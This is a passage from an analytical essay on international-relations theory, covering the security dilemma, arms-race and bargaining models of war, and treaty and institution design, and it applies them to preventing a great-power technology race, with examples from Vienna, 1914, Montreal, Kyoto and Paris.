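Classical realists trace the struggle for power to human nature. In *Politics Among Nations*, first published in 1948, Morgenthau (1978) held that politics obeys objective laws rooted in human nature, and that people who challenge those laws risk failure. He told statesmen to define the national interest in terms of power and to pursue it prudently, weighing the likely consequences of even seemingly moral actions. He distrusted governments that confuse their own aspirations with the moral law, and he became an early critic of the US war in Vietnam.

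Kenneth Waltz's theory does not depend on human nature. Slenzok explains in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that Waltz borrowed his method from economics. Economists can explain a market without a theory of each firm, and Waltz explained international politics by its anarchic structure without looking inside each state. He thought states mainly want to survive, and that a state which grabs too much power frightens the others into combining against it. Defensive realists like him therefore advise a state to acquire enough power to be safe and then stop. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz answered critics who thought changed conditions had made his theory obsolete. He expected a new balance to form against the United States but admitted that his theory could not predict when, so it is of little help to a government planning for the next ten years.

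Offensive realists doubt that a state can ever know it has enough power. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of John Mearsheimer's work, sets out his view that even powerful states seldom feel secure while others have significant power, so they keep trying to increase their share. He expects any state that gets the chance to try to become too powerful to be challenged by any rival close enough to threaten it. On this view, states should gain power whenever the likely benefit exceeds the risk, and stop any other state from dominating its own region.

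Suppose a rival starts to build a large navy. Morgenthau would ask what the rival hopes to gain and whether a minor concession would satisfy it. Waltz would recommend enough ships to defend the coast, and Mearsheimer would recommend outbuilding the rival while it is still behind. A realist proposal could therefore lead to an agreement or to an arms race.

### The security dilemma

Defensive and offensive realists disagree partly about whether states can make themselves safe without threatening others. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, called the difficulty of doing so the security dilemma. He regarded the nuclear standoff of his day as an extreme case of a very old problem, which arises wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group arms because it cannot be sure that the others won't attack. The others cannot be sure that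 it armed only to protect itself, so they arm too, and all end up poorer and no safer.

The weapons a state acquires to protect itself can also threaten other states. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with a householder who puts bars on his windows, which alarms only burglars. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. His argument was reasonable, but so was the German reply that Britain could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel.

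Governments sometimes overlook the dilemma. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after working out what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether preparing to attack looks different from preparing to defend. Combining these two conditions gives four cases.

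| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous case a peaceful state has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and does best to strike first in a crisis. If defence has the advantage but preparations look alike, a state's new arms add more to its own safety than they take from its neighbour's, so two states that do not demand perfect security can both have enough. Jervis thought this case fitted most of history, since walls and rivers help a defender but the army behind them can also march. If attack has the advantage but looks different, peaceful states can buy defensive weapons and watch for the other kind, though a nervous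 one may still strike first. In the doubly stable case a peaceful state has no reason to buy offensive weapons, and an aggressor reveals itself by buying them. (Missile submarines that can retaliate against cities but cannot find each other were Jervis's nuclear example.)

It also helps if states can absorb a surprise attack or a broken promise, because they then need not react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. In the assurance game between two racing states, some protection against being left behind might raise the payoff for being careful while the rival races from 0 to one half. Being careful would then make sense if the rival had a one-in-three chance of being careful too, instead of one in two. But if the protection can also be used to attack, the rival becomes less safe and the dilemma returns.

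### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wanted to know when mutual fear would settle down and when it would run away. His model describes how fast each side adds to its arms. If *x* is one state's level of arms and *y* is its rival's, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The rival's equation has the same form, with *x* and *y* exchanged. The number *k* measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* measures how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The number *g* stands for grievances, which lead a state to arm even if its rival has no weapons.

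If the two states are alike, both stop arming when *x* and *y* equal g/(a − k). With *k* = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *g* = 1, that level is 2. If both begin at 4, each finds the burden too heavy and cuts back. If *k* rises to 1.2, each state reacts more strongly to its rival's weapons than to the burden of its own, and armament grows without limit. Each adds arms at a rate of 1.4 when both have 2, and at a rate of 3 when both have 10.

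Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, explained *g* as a feeling about "the treaty-situation" and allowed it to be negative for a state that is content with existing treaties. If *k* is still 1.2 but both states are content, with *g* = −1, they disarm when both begin below 5 and race when both begin above it. The same two governments, with the same fears, can therefore disarm or race depending on how many weapons they already have. Grievance also matters when a race is stable. With *k* = 0.5, raising *g* from 1 to 3 triples the level at which both states settle, from 2 to 6.

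Richardson called this treatment of nations a caricature, and the evidence for it is thin. He found support in the spending of the two European alliances, which grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that lobbying by domestic arms industries could produce the same growth without any reaction to a rival. Attempts to fit the equations to military spending have found few stable relationships. India and Pakistan seemed to follow a pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The model still helps show why a small rise in suspicion can turn a stable rivalry into an arms race, but it is not suited to forecasting.

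The states in Richardson's model also make no choices. Richardson himself said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and Fearon similarly objects, in a paper on arming, that the model's states react automatically and never decide whether to attack.

### Why a declining state may attack

Leaders who do stop to think have a strong reason to avoid war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observed that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that states have secrets about their strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff. Another, which matters more for a technological race, is that a state growing stronger cannot commit itself to keeping today's bargain.

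Suppose two states, one of them declining, dispute something worth 1, and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.5 to it and 0.3 to its rival. Any division that gives the declining state between 0.5 and 0.7 would leave both better off than war.

The declining state's chance of winning will soon fall to 0.3. War will then be worth 0.2 to it and 0.6 to its rival, so the rival will never accept a deal that gives it more than 0.4. The rival may promise it a permanent 0.5 to avoid a war today, but will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state gets 0.5 by fighting now and at most 0.4 by waiting, so it fights. Waiting is worse because the shift in power, 0.3, exceeds the joint cost of war, 0.2. If its chance were going to fall only to 0.45, it could still get as much as 0.55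 by waiting, and might do so.

The example assumes that the shift comes soon. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that a shift larger than the joint cost of war leads to fighting if states give enough weight to the future. The rival could hand over everything in dispute until the shift arrives. If the period before the shift accounted for more than a sixth of the total value at stake, and the rival conceded as much as possible afterwards, the declining state would do better to accept than to fight.

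In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it is greedy, misunderstands its rival or expects to be attacked. The rising state can remove this motive by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, as an example of such restraint. Powell adds that bargaining over things that themselves confer power need not lead to war if power shifts in small steps, because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms. Bargaining over something that changes the odds all at once, such as a mountain pass, is more dangerous.

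An advantage to striking first creates the same difficulty. If two equal states would each win with probability 0.65 by attacking and 0.35 by being attacked, each needs at least 0.55 of what they dispute to refrain, and those shares add up to more than the whole. Repeated dealings do not help if the loser may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this has often caused war by itself, but even a smaller advantage leaves less room for agreement. Powell also describes wars that states fight to escape the expense of deterring an enemy year after year, which Slantchev's lecture notes *The Causes of War* (2005) list as "costs of peace". The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence and concludes that the risk of an attack is significant.

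Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, contradicts the usual argument for a balance of power. Organski thought the danger of war was greatest when a dissatisfied challenger drew level with the leading state, since a clear hierarchy gives the weaker side no hope of winning. He and Jacek Kugler later found that major wars among the leading contenders had come when one was overtaking another, although only about half of such transitions led to war. The United States overtook Britain peacefully, which Organski and Kugler would attribute to American satisfaction with the existing order.

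Organski first expected the challenger to start the war, whereas Fearon's argument implies that the declining leader would. Equality alone is not dangerous in Fearon's model, because two equal states can accept an equal split as long as neither expects to fall behind. The danger arises when power shifts too fast for the states to bargain over the change. Advocates of a balance of power therefore have to explain how it would survive a sudden breakthrough by one side.

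### The Concert of Europe and 1914

The best example in favor of a balance of power is the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers consulted each other after defeating Napoleon. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed in 1815 to hold regular meetings, and France joined them in 1818. No two of these five powers fought each other until the Crimean War in 1854, although they had been at war for most of the previous generation.

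The great powers kept the peace through threats and compensation. At the Congress of Vienna, Russia wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony in return for the Polish land it would lose. Austria, Britain and France secretly agreed in January 1815 to fight if necessary. Prussia then settled for part of Saxony and land on the Rhine. When the Belgians revolted against their Dutch king in 1830, France could have tried to annex the country, but the French king declined the Belgian throne on behalf of his son, and a conference in London arranged for Belgium to become independent and neutral.

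The members wanted different things from the Concert, which Jervis attributes to how vulnerable each was. Britain was an island with little fear of revolution, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and restless subjects, and might be too late if it waited for a threat to become clear. Its chancellor, Metternich, therefore wanted the great powers to supervise the internal politics of smaller states, which Britain refused to endorse. Any group of powers that tries to manage a common danger is likely to have a similar disagreement, because the most exposed member will want rules that the safest member finds intrusive.

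Historians also dispute whether the Concert was a balance of power. Paul Schroeder argued that Britain and Russia were far stronger than the rest, and that peace rested on their joint leadership and on rules that all five powers accepted. If he is right, some of the credit for the peace belongs to hegemony and liberal internationalism. His doubts also fit how the powers handled problems other than war. The congress condemned the slave trade in 1815 but set no date for ending it, and the British navy did the most to suppress it.

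The great powers could still cooperate shortly before the First World War. In 1912 and 1913 their ambassadors met in London during the Balkan wars, created an independent Albania and made Montenegro give up a town it had captured. In July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb murdered the heir to the Austrian throne, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, proposed another conference. Germany refused, and within ten days most of the great powers were at war.

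Fearon's account of preventive war explains part of this. German leaders believed that Russia's growing army would soon let it press Austria hard in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint would have been worthless, because Austria could not have enforced it once Russia was stronger. Fearon does not think this fear alone produced the war, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would stand aside, but it made the Germans more willing to run the risk.

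Jervis emphasises that generals mistakenly believed military technology favoured the attack, so they raced to mobilise. Defence was much stronger, as the trenches soon showed, and Jervis thinks Germany and France could both have made themselves secure with good fortifications. He admits that his theory has trouble explaining why the same powers had avoided war in earlier crises. The generals' error is still a warning for anyone who relies on a balance built around a new technology, because rivals will act on their beliefs about it before anyone has seen it used in war.

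A realist can reply that the balance did work, because a coalition stopped Germany from dominating Europe. But that took four years of war and millions of deaths. Balancing protects the independence of great powers through threats, and through war when threats fail, so it is a poor remedy for a danger that war would make worse.

### Resentment

The bargains that kept the great powers at peace often harmed people who had no part in them. The Congress of Vienna put Belgium under the Dutch king and most of Poland under the tsar, and both revolted in 1830. Critics of realism argue that such bargains provoke revenge, particularly when the loser is a great power that will recover.

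The standard comparison is between France after 1815 and Germany after 1919. France had conquered much of Europe and taken Napoleon back after a first, lenient peace. The victors still left it with roughly its borders of 1790. They demanded 700 million francs and an occupation of up to five years, but France paid, the troops left after three years, and France joined the Concert as an equal. Germany had no real chance to negotiate its treaty and signed under threat of renewed war. It lost about an eighth of its territory in Europe and had to accept responsibility for the damage. In 1921 the Allies demanded 132 billion gold marks, of which Germany paid a small part. It joined the League of Nations only in 1926 and started another war in 1939.

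The comparison supports the critics less strongly than they suggest. The Nazis, who promised to tear up the treaty, won under 3 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, after the slump had put millions out of work. Leniency also didn't reconcile France for ever. Louis-Napoleon, who came to power in 1848, wanted to undo the settlement of 1815, and in 1859 he fought Austria over Italy. Generosity seems to have delayed a French challenge by several decades, which is a great deal, but it didn't remove the grievance.

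In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), Jonathan Renshon estimated each state's status from the network of diplomats that states send to one another and compared it with the state's material power. States with less status than their power would lead them to expect were significantly more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. Renshon also found that starting and winning conflicts raised a state's status over the next five and ten years, so an aggrieved government may be right to think that force will bring it respect.

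This is evidence that grievance matters, though it does not directly measure resentment of a peace settlement. States whose power exceeds their status are often rising states, which may fight for other reasons. The number of diplomats in a capital is also a crude measure of respect.

Realists can reasonably reply that many beaten nations are resentful, but only those that regain their strength can act on it. After 1919 Germany was still potentially the strongest state in Europe, with weak new states to its east, and the American guarantee that France had expected never took effect. The French writer Jacques Bainville complained in 1920 that the peace was too gentle for all the harshness in it. After 1945 the victors treated Germany far more severely, dividing it and taking about a quarter of its pre-war territory, yet Germany did not seek revenge. Realists credit the American and Soviet armies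 stationed there, while liberals credit the institutions that West Germany joined as a partner. Since West Germany had both foreign troops and these institutions, its case doesn't show which explanation is right.

Morgenthau's prudence also gives a realist reason to be generous. A statesman who weighs consequences will consider the loser's anger, which corresponds to a higher *g* in Richardson's model and leaves both sides with more weapons. A harsh settlement is therefore safe only if the winners can keep the loser weak for as long as its resentment lasts. This is difficult when power depends on knowledge, because knowledge spreads more easily than territory changes hands.

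### Gains that help a rival more

Even a bargain that nobody resents may fail because one party gains more from it than the other. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states under anarchy worry about such gaps, since today's partner may use its extra gain against them tomorrow. He meant this as a criticism of theorists who expected institutions to secure cooperation. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

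U = V − k(W − V)

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures its sensitivity to the gap (a different *k* from Richardson's). If a trade agreement would bring one state 3 and its partner 5, the first state's satisfaction is 3 − 2*k*. It refuses the deal once *k* is greater than 1.5, although both would have been richer. A payment of 1 from the partner would close the gap and make the deal acceptable at any *k*.

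Powell replied in 1991 that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, they care about a partner's relative gain when the partner could use it to attack them successfully. Cooperation breaks down if war would do little enough damage to make such an attack worthwhile, but states can accept unequal gains when war would be very destructive. On this view, *k* depends on military technology and on relations between the two states. A government might fear a rival's gain from a deal on missile parts but ignore its gain from a deal on wheat.

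Duncan Snidal, the critic of hegemonic stability theory, replied to Grieco in the same year that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation most effectively when there are only two states. When there are several rivals of similar size, the same concern gives a state a reason to cooperate. Suppose five states are competing and two of them make the deal that brings 5 to one and 3 to the other. The second state falls 2 behind its partner but moves 3 ahead of each of the other three. If it refuses the deal, one of those three may take its place.

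Neither reply always holds in practice. In 1989 American politicians objected to sharing fighter-aircraft technology with Japan, an ally, because they feared that Japanese firms would use it to compete with Boeing. President Bush renegotiated the deal. Commercial rivalry was enough to make the gap matter, even though nobody expected a war and there were other aircraft makers in the market.

Both replies to Grieco are weakest when two great powers are competing for a decisive advantage. No other rivals of similar size make the gap between them matter less, and the leader might be able to use its gain without much harm to itself. A deal between them would have to keep the gap small as the technology advances, through equal limits or shared results, or give the weaker side protection that does not depend on the stronger side's promises.

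## Relying on treaties and international institutions

Liberal internationalists think states can get this kind of protection from law, inspection and shared institutions, even when they do not trust each other's promises.

### From Kant to the United Nations

Immanuel Kant wrote *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) in the form of a treaty. Its main articles called for a republican constitution in every state, a league of free states, and a right of foreigners to arrive in another country without meeting hostility. Kant thought that citizens would hesitate to approve a war they would have to fight and pay for. He rejected a world government because he expected it to become a despotism and then collapse, so his league had no power to compel its members.

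The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, added a promise of collective security. Its members agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all and to cut off trade with the attacker. But each member hoped others would bear the burden of enforcing this. When Italy invaded Abyssinia in 1935, League members banned some trade with Italy but kept selling it oil, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The United States never joined the League, and Japan, Germany and Italy all left it.

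In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave its Security Council authority to order sanctions and the use of force. They also gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats and a veto, so the Council can act against an aggressor only if none of the five objects. Since then, most day-to-day cooperation has taken place in narrower bodies that deal with matters such as tariffs, air traffic or disease, and modern liberal theory is mainly about these bodies. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, separate their theory from Wilson's idea of collective security and expect states to cooperate only where they share significant interests.

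### Why selfish states might keep a bargain

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane asked whether cooperation could continue without American economic dominance, which seemed to be fading. He adopted the realists' assumption that states are rational and selfish, but argued that the realists' pessimism does not follow from it. He pointed out that states may fail to cooperate even if their interests do not conflict, just as Romeo and Juliet want to marry each other but die because a friar fails to deliver a letter.

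Institutions can help states cooperate in several ways, which Mearsheimer (1994) summarises fairly in *The False Promise of International Institutions* before attacking the theory. Inspections and regular reports make cheating more likely to be caught and warn the victim in time to protect itself. A standing forum with settled procedures makes each new bargain easier to negotiate and monitor. It also lets states link issues, so that a state that cheats on fishing may lose a concession on tariffs. Because the same states meet repeatedly, a state with a reputation for cheating will find it harder to get agreements in future.

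The value of meeting again is easy to calculate for the race between two states that is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they play it every year. Mutual care still brings each of them 3 and mutual haste 1, while a lone racer gets 4 and its careful rival 0. Each state promises to take care until the other races, and to race for ever afterwards. Let *δ* be the weight that a government puts on next year compared with this year. It will be low if the government is impatient or doubts that the game will continue. The two policies are then worth

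always taking care: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

cheating now: 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Taking care is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4(1 − *δ*) + *δ*, which requires *δ* to be at least one third. A government that weights next year half as much as this year gets 6 from taking care and 5 from cheating, so it keeps the bargain. If it weights next year only a quarter as much, it gets 4 from taking care and about 4.3 from cheating, so it races.

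By the same calculation, inspections allow less patient states to sustain cooperation. If the victim needs two years to notice that its rival is racing, the cheater collects 4 twice before the punishment starts, and *δ* must be at least 0.58. Inspections that uncover cheating within a year lower that minimum to one third. States also need more patience if the punishment is mild. In Keohane's version of the game, each side gets 2 rather than 1 when both cheat, which raises the minimum to one half.

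Repetition helps much less if cheating once may end the contest. Suppose a lone racer has a probability *w* of gaining a decisive advantage before its rival can respond, after which it gets 4 every year. The required weight becomes 1/(3(1 − *w*)). It is two thirds when *w* is one half, and no amount of patience is enough once *w* exceeds two thirds. Mearsheimer makes the same objection to relying on repetition in military matters.

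A threat to race forever is also hard to believe, since both states would gain by resuming cooperation. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) therefore considers a milder strategy, which the game theorist Roger Myerson named Getting-Even. The cheater has to take care for a year while its victim races. The victim gets 4 that year, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheater gets 4 and then 0 instead of 3 in both years, so the required weight on the future is still one third.

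This works for two states, but a third capable competitor can undermine the bargain. If we subtract 1 from every payoff, the race is identical to one of Barrett's examples, in which each careful state gives up 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every state, including itself. If one of three states cheats, the other two get 3 each in the year they punish it. They would get 5 each by forgiving it at once, so their threat to punish isn't credible.

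### Why large treaties tend to be weak

Barrett applied the same reasoning to global problems. Suppose each of 100 identical states can cut its emissions at a cost of 10. Each state's cut gives every state, including the one that cuts, a benefit of 4. No state will cut alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 4. States can choose whether to sign a treaty. Those that sign do whatever is best for them as a group, and Barrett assumes that they always keep their word.

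| Number of members | What members do | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Neither cuts | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | All cut | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | All cut | 6 | 16 |
| 100 | All cut | 390 | No outsiders |

Two members would each get a benefit of 8 for a cost of 10, so they do nothing. Three members each get 12 for a cost of 10, a net gain of 2, so they cut. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cutting and the deserter's net gain falls from 2 to 0. An outsider gains 12 while the three members cut but would gain only 6 as a fourth member, so it stays out. A treaty with four members would be unstable for the same reason, since the other three would keep cutting if one left, and the deserter would go from 6 to 12.

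Only the treaty with three members is therefore stable, and it gives the world a total gain of 1,170 out of a possible 39,000. All hundred states would like everyone to cut emissions, but a state that left a treaty of all hundred would get 396 instead of 390. Its former partners would not punish it by abandoning their own cuts, because that would also harm the climate for them.

Now suppose cutting costs each state 399. Each state gains 1 if all cooperate. If one state leaves, the other 99 would each lose 3 by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left loses its gain too. A treaty with all hundred members is therefore stable, but it brings them little. Barrett concluded that states can sustain worldwide cooperation only when the total gains from it are small. He had already found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that treaties add little when many countries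 share a resource.

This result bears on a dispute about why states usually obey the treaties they sign. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that states have largely accepted a norm of keeping their agreements, and that sanctions are rare and do little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states obey because most treaties require little more than what they would have done anyway. Barrett observed that international law requires states to keep the treaties they have joined but lets them choose whether to join. In his example, every member complies, but 97 states remain outside the treaty.

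Real states are not identical, and some have their own reasons to cut emissions. China emits about 30% of the world's carbon dioxide, so it gets a larger share of the benefit from its own cuts than the states in Barrett's example do. A government may also close coal plants to clean up city air, or because solar power has become cheaper. The example probably makes the prospects for voluntary cuts look worse than they are, but it still gives a good reason to ask what would happen to a treaty if one important member left.

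### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Osmani and Tol note that pessimistic models of this kind cannot explain the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals. It has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. According to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental news site Earth.Org, the treaty has phased out 98 per cent of these substances.

Barrett attributes much of the difference to trade restrictions. The protocol bars its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and from importing products that contain them, such as refrigerators, from those countries. In the example with 100 states, a state that leaves a treaty saves its cost of 10 and loses the benefit of 4 from its own cut, a net gain of 6. Any penalty above 6 makes staying the better choice, and if other states impose the penalty from the start, outsiders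 have a reason to join.

The payoffs were also unusually favourable. Barrett estimated that the benefits of a ban so far exceeded its cost for rich countries that each would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The remaining difficulty was to bring in poorer countries and stop factories from moving there. In 1990 rich countries set up a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to safer chemicals. The protocol's success is good evidence that penalties and payments can work, but weaker evidence that diplomats could repeat it where cuts are expensive.

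At Kyoto in 1997, high-income countries agreed to limit their emissions to 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind, and President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. A party that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. Canada, which was far above its target, avoided this by announcing in December 2011 that it would leave.

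The countries that remained bound by their targets met them, some by buying credits from others, and several in eastern Europe because their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. World emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto had a penalty for members that failed to comply but none for countries that stayed outside, which Barrett considered its crucial difference from Montreal.

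The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. Governments must submit a new plan every five years and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for missing a target or setting a weak one. They hoped that public attention and the example of other countries would make the plans more ambitious over time. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century, well above the agreement's goal of staying well below 2. The estimate is lower than forecasts from before 2015, though part of the improvement is due to falling prices for solar panels and batteries.

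The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined under President Biden within months. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a second withdrawal and also ordered the country to leave the World Health Organization, of which it was the largest funder. Both withdrawals took effect in January 2026.

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering the government to leave 66 more organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) notes that the 66 include the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris, and the panel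 of scientists that advises governments on the climate. The memorandum, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review Trump had ordered in February 2025.

These exits differ in kind. A party to the climate convention must give a year's notice before leaving. Many UN bodies have no separate membership to give up, and the IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026) explains that withdrawing from a UN body means ending American participation or funding. A later president can also easily reverse an exit, as happened with the Paris Agreement. But a bargain that depends on *δ* is hard to sustain with a partner that may leave every four years.

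When the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, no other country had followed the United States out. In Barrett's example, a treaty among three countries collapses when one leaves, because the others were cutting emissions only as part of a deal. Paris survived partly because governments had promised what they were mostly willing to do anyway. An arms treaty between two powers would be more like Barrett's example, since neither would keep limiting its weapons after the other left.

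### Penalties for staying out

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a club of countries that would each keep a price on carbon dioxide at or above an agreed minimum, through either a tax or permits. Members would also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. He calculated what the United States would gain or lose, in billions of dollars a year, if every other high-income country had joined and the minimum price were 25 dollars a ton.

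| | United States stays out | United States joins | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| Tariff of 4 per cent | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the country does better to stay out and enjoy other people's cuts. A tariff of 4 per cent reverses the result, mostly through trade. Outside the club the United States would lose 15.6 billion dollars a year to other countries' tariffs, and inside it would gain 36.7 billion by charging tariffs to the remaining outsiders. (A cynic might notice that much of the reward for protecting the climate consists of permission to tax foreigners.)

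Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. None of them joined without a tariff. At 25 dollars a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains, and at 50 dollars a 5 per cent tariff captured nearly all of them. With full membership, prices of 25, 50 and 100 dollars would cut emissions by 18, 36 and 72 per cent. But at 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in. Most countries preferred the tariff to such expensive cuts, which left too few members for the tariff to do outsiders much harm. At medium tariffs, aiming for 100 dollars led to a lower carbon price across the world than aiming for 50.

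These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. But China answered American tariffs in 2025 with its own tariffs and limits on exports of rare-earth metals, which foreign factories need. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon that foreign producers emit in making goods such as steel and cement. This is the closest real policy to a climate club, though it is milder.

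*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes a way to reduce the number of countries that have to agree. An inner group sets its own carbon price, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The inner group cuts emissions more because its cuts oblige others to cut too. In the model, this achieves four and a half times the reduction that countries would make without coordination. However, the stable inner group consists of the United States and the European Union, and the United States has just withdrawn from international climate cooperation.

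A tariff can get a state to comply with a treaty if the state values its exports more than whatever the treaty forbids. Many governments value their exports more than their use of coal. But a great power that expects to gain a decisive advantage by racing might gladly pay a 4 per cent tariff, and it could probably retaliate. A club of states trying to prevent a race would need to withhold something essential to racing.

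### Rules that do not bind everyone

Critics who accept that treaties can work often add that powerful states escape them. The Security Council is the clearest case, because the UN Charter gives only its five permanent members a veto. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza, its sixth veto of such a resolution during the war.

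Defenders of the veto usually argue that the great powers would not have joined the United Nations without it. The League of Nations' experience supports this, since it lost most of the states whose restraint mattered. The veto also prevents the Security Council from voting for a war against a nuclear power. Neither argument helps Ukrainians much, but without the veto the Council would probably have expelled or lost Russia, and it would still have had no safe way to drive the Russian army out of Ukraine.

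The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, has about 125 member states. The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined. The Court can still prosecute their citizens for crimes on a member's territory, and the UN Security Council can refer other cases to it. The United States, Russia and China each have a veto on the Council, so they can help send other countries' leaders to a court they have refused to join, or block their referral. The Council referred Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014.

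Until 2022, everyone the International Criminal Court had publicly charged was African. Several African governments had asked it to investigate, which weakens the accusation that it was biased against Africans but doesn't remove it. The Court issued warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024. President Biden called the first justified and the second outrageous. Whether that was a double standard depends on how alike the cases are, and Israel's defenders say Israeli courts could have dealt with any crimes. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

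In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. The Philippines had brought the case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had also joined. China had exempted itself in 2006 from compulsory rulings on sea boundaries and military activities, but the tribunal decided that most of the case fell outside that exemption. China refused to take part, rejected the ruling and kept its base on Mischief Reef, which the tribunal had placed in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone.

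American officials urged China to comply, although the United States has never ratified the convention and had itself rejected a ruling by the International Court of Justice. In 1986 the court found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

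Even so, an unequal rule can restrain people. A speed limit that exempts government ministers still slows everyone else. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in 2023 because South Africa, as a member of the Court, would have had a duty to arrest him, although he visited Mongolia, another member, a year later and was not arrested. President Bush lifted tariffs on steel in 2003 after the World Trade Organization ruled against them and the European Union was ready to retaliate. The South China Sea award has had less effect on Chinese ships, but it gave Vietnam, Indonesia and other neighbours a legal argument they have used in their own protests.

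Keohane expected the preferences of the most powerful states to count most in international institutions. Weak states join because they expect to be no worse off inside than outside, though powerful states may have first made it unpleasant to be outside. On this view, a biased institution can still be worth having for its weaker members. The argument is much less reassuring about a race between great powers, because the states in the race would be the ones that can exempt themselves from the rules.

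### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Individual cases can support almost any opinion of treaties, so a systematic count is useful. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that tried to measure treaties' effects. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that over ten years the team searched 11 databases, sifted 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. The team reviewed them all and combined the numerical results of the 82 better ones.

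They found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties in other fields mostly did not. The treaties that worked seemed to do so more through shared norms and social pressure than through slow legal processes. Enforcement was the only feature negotiators could control that showed promise of making environmental, human rights and similar treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman draw the same lesson for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

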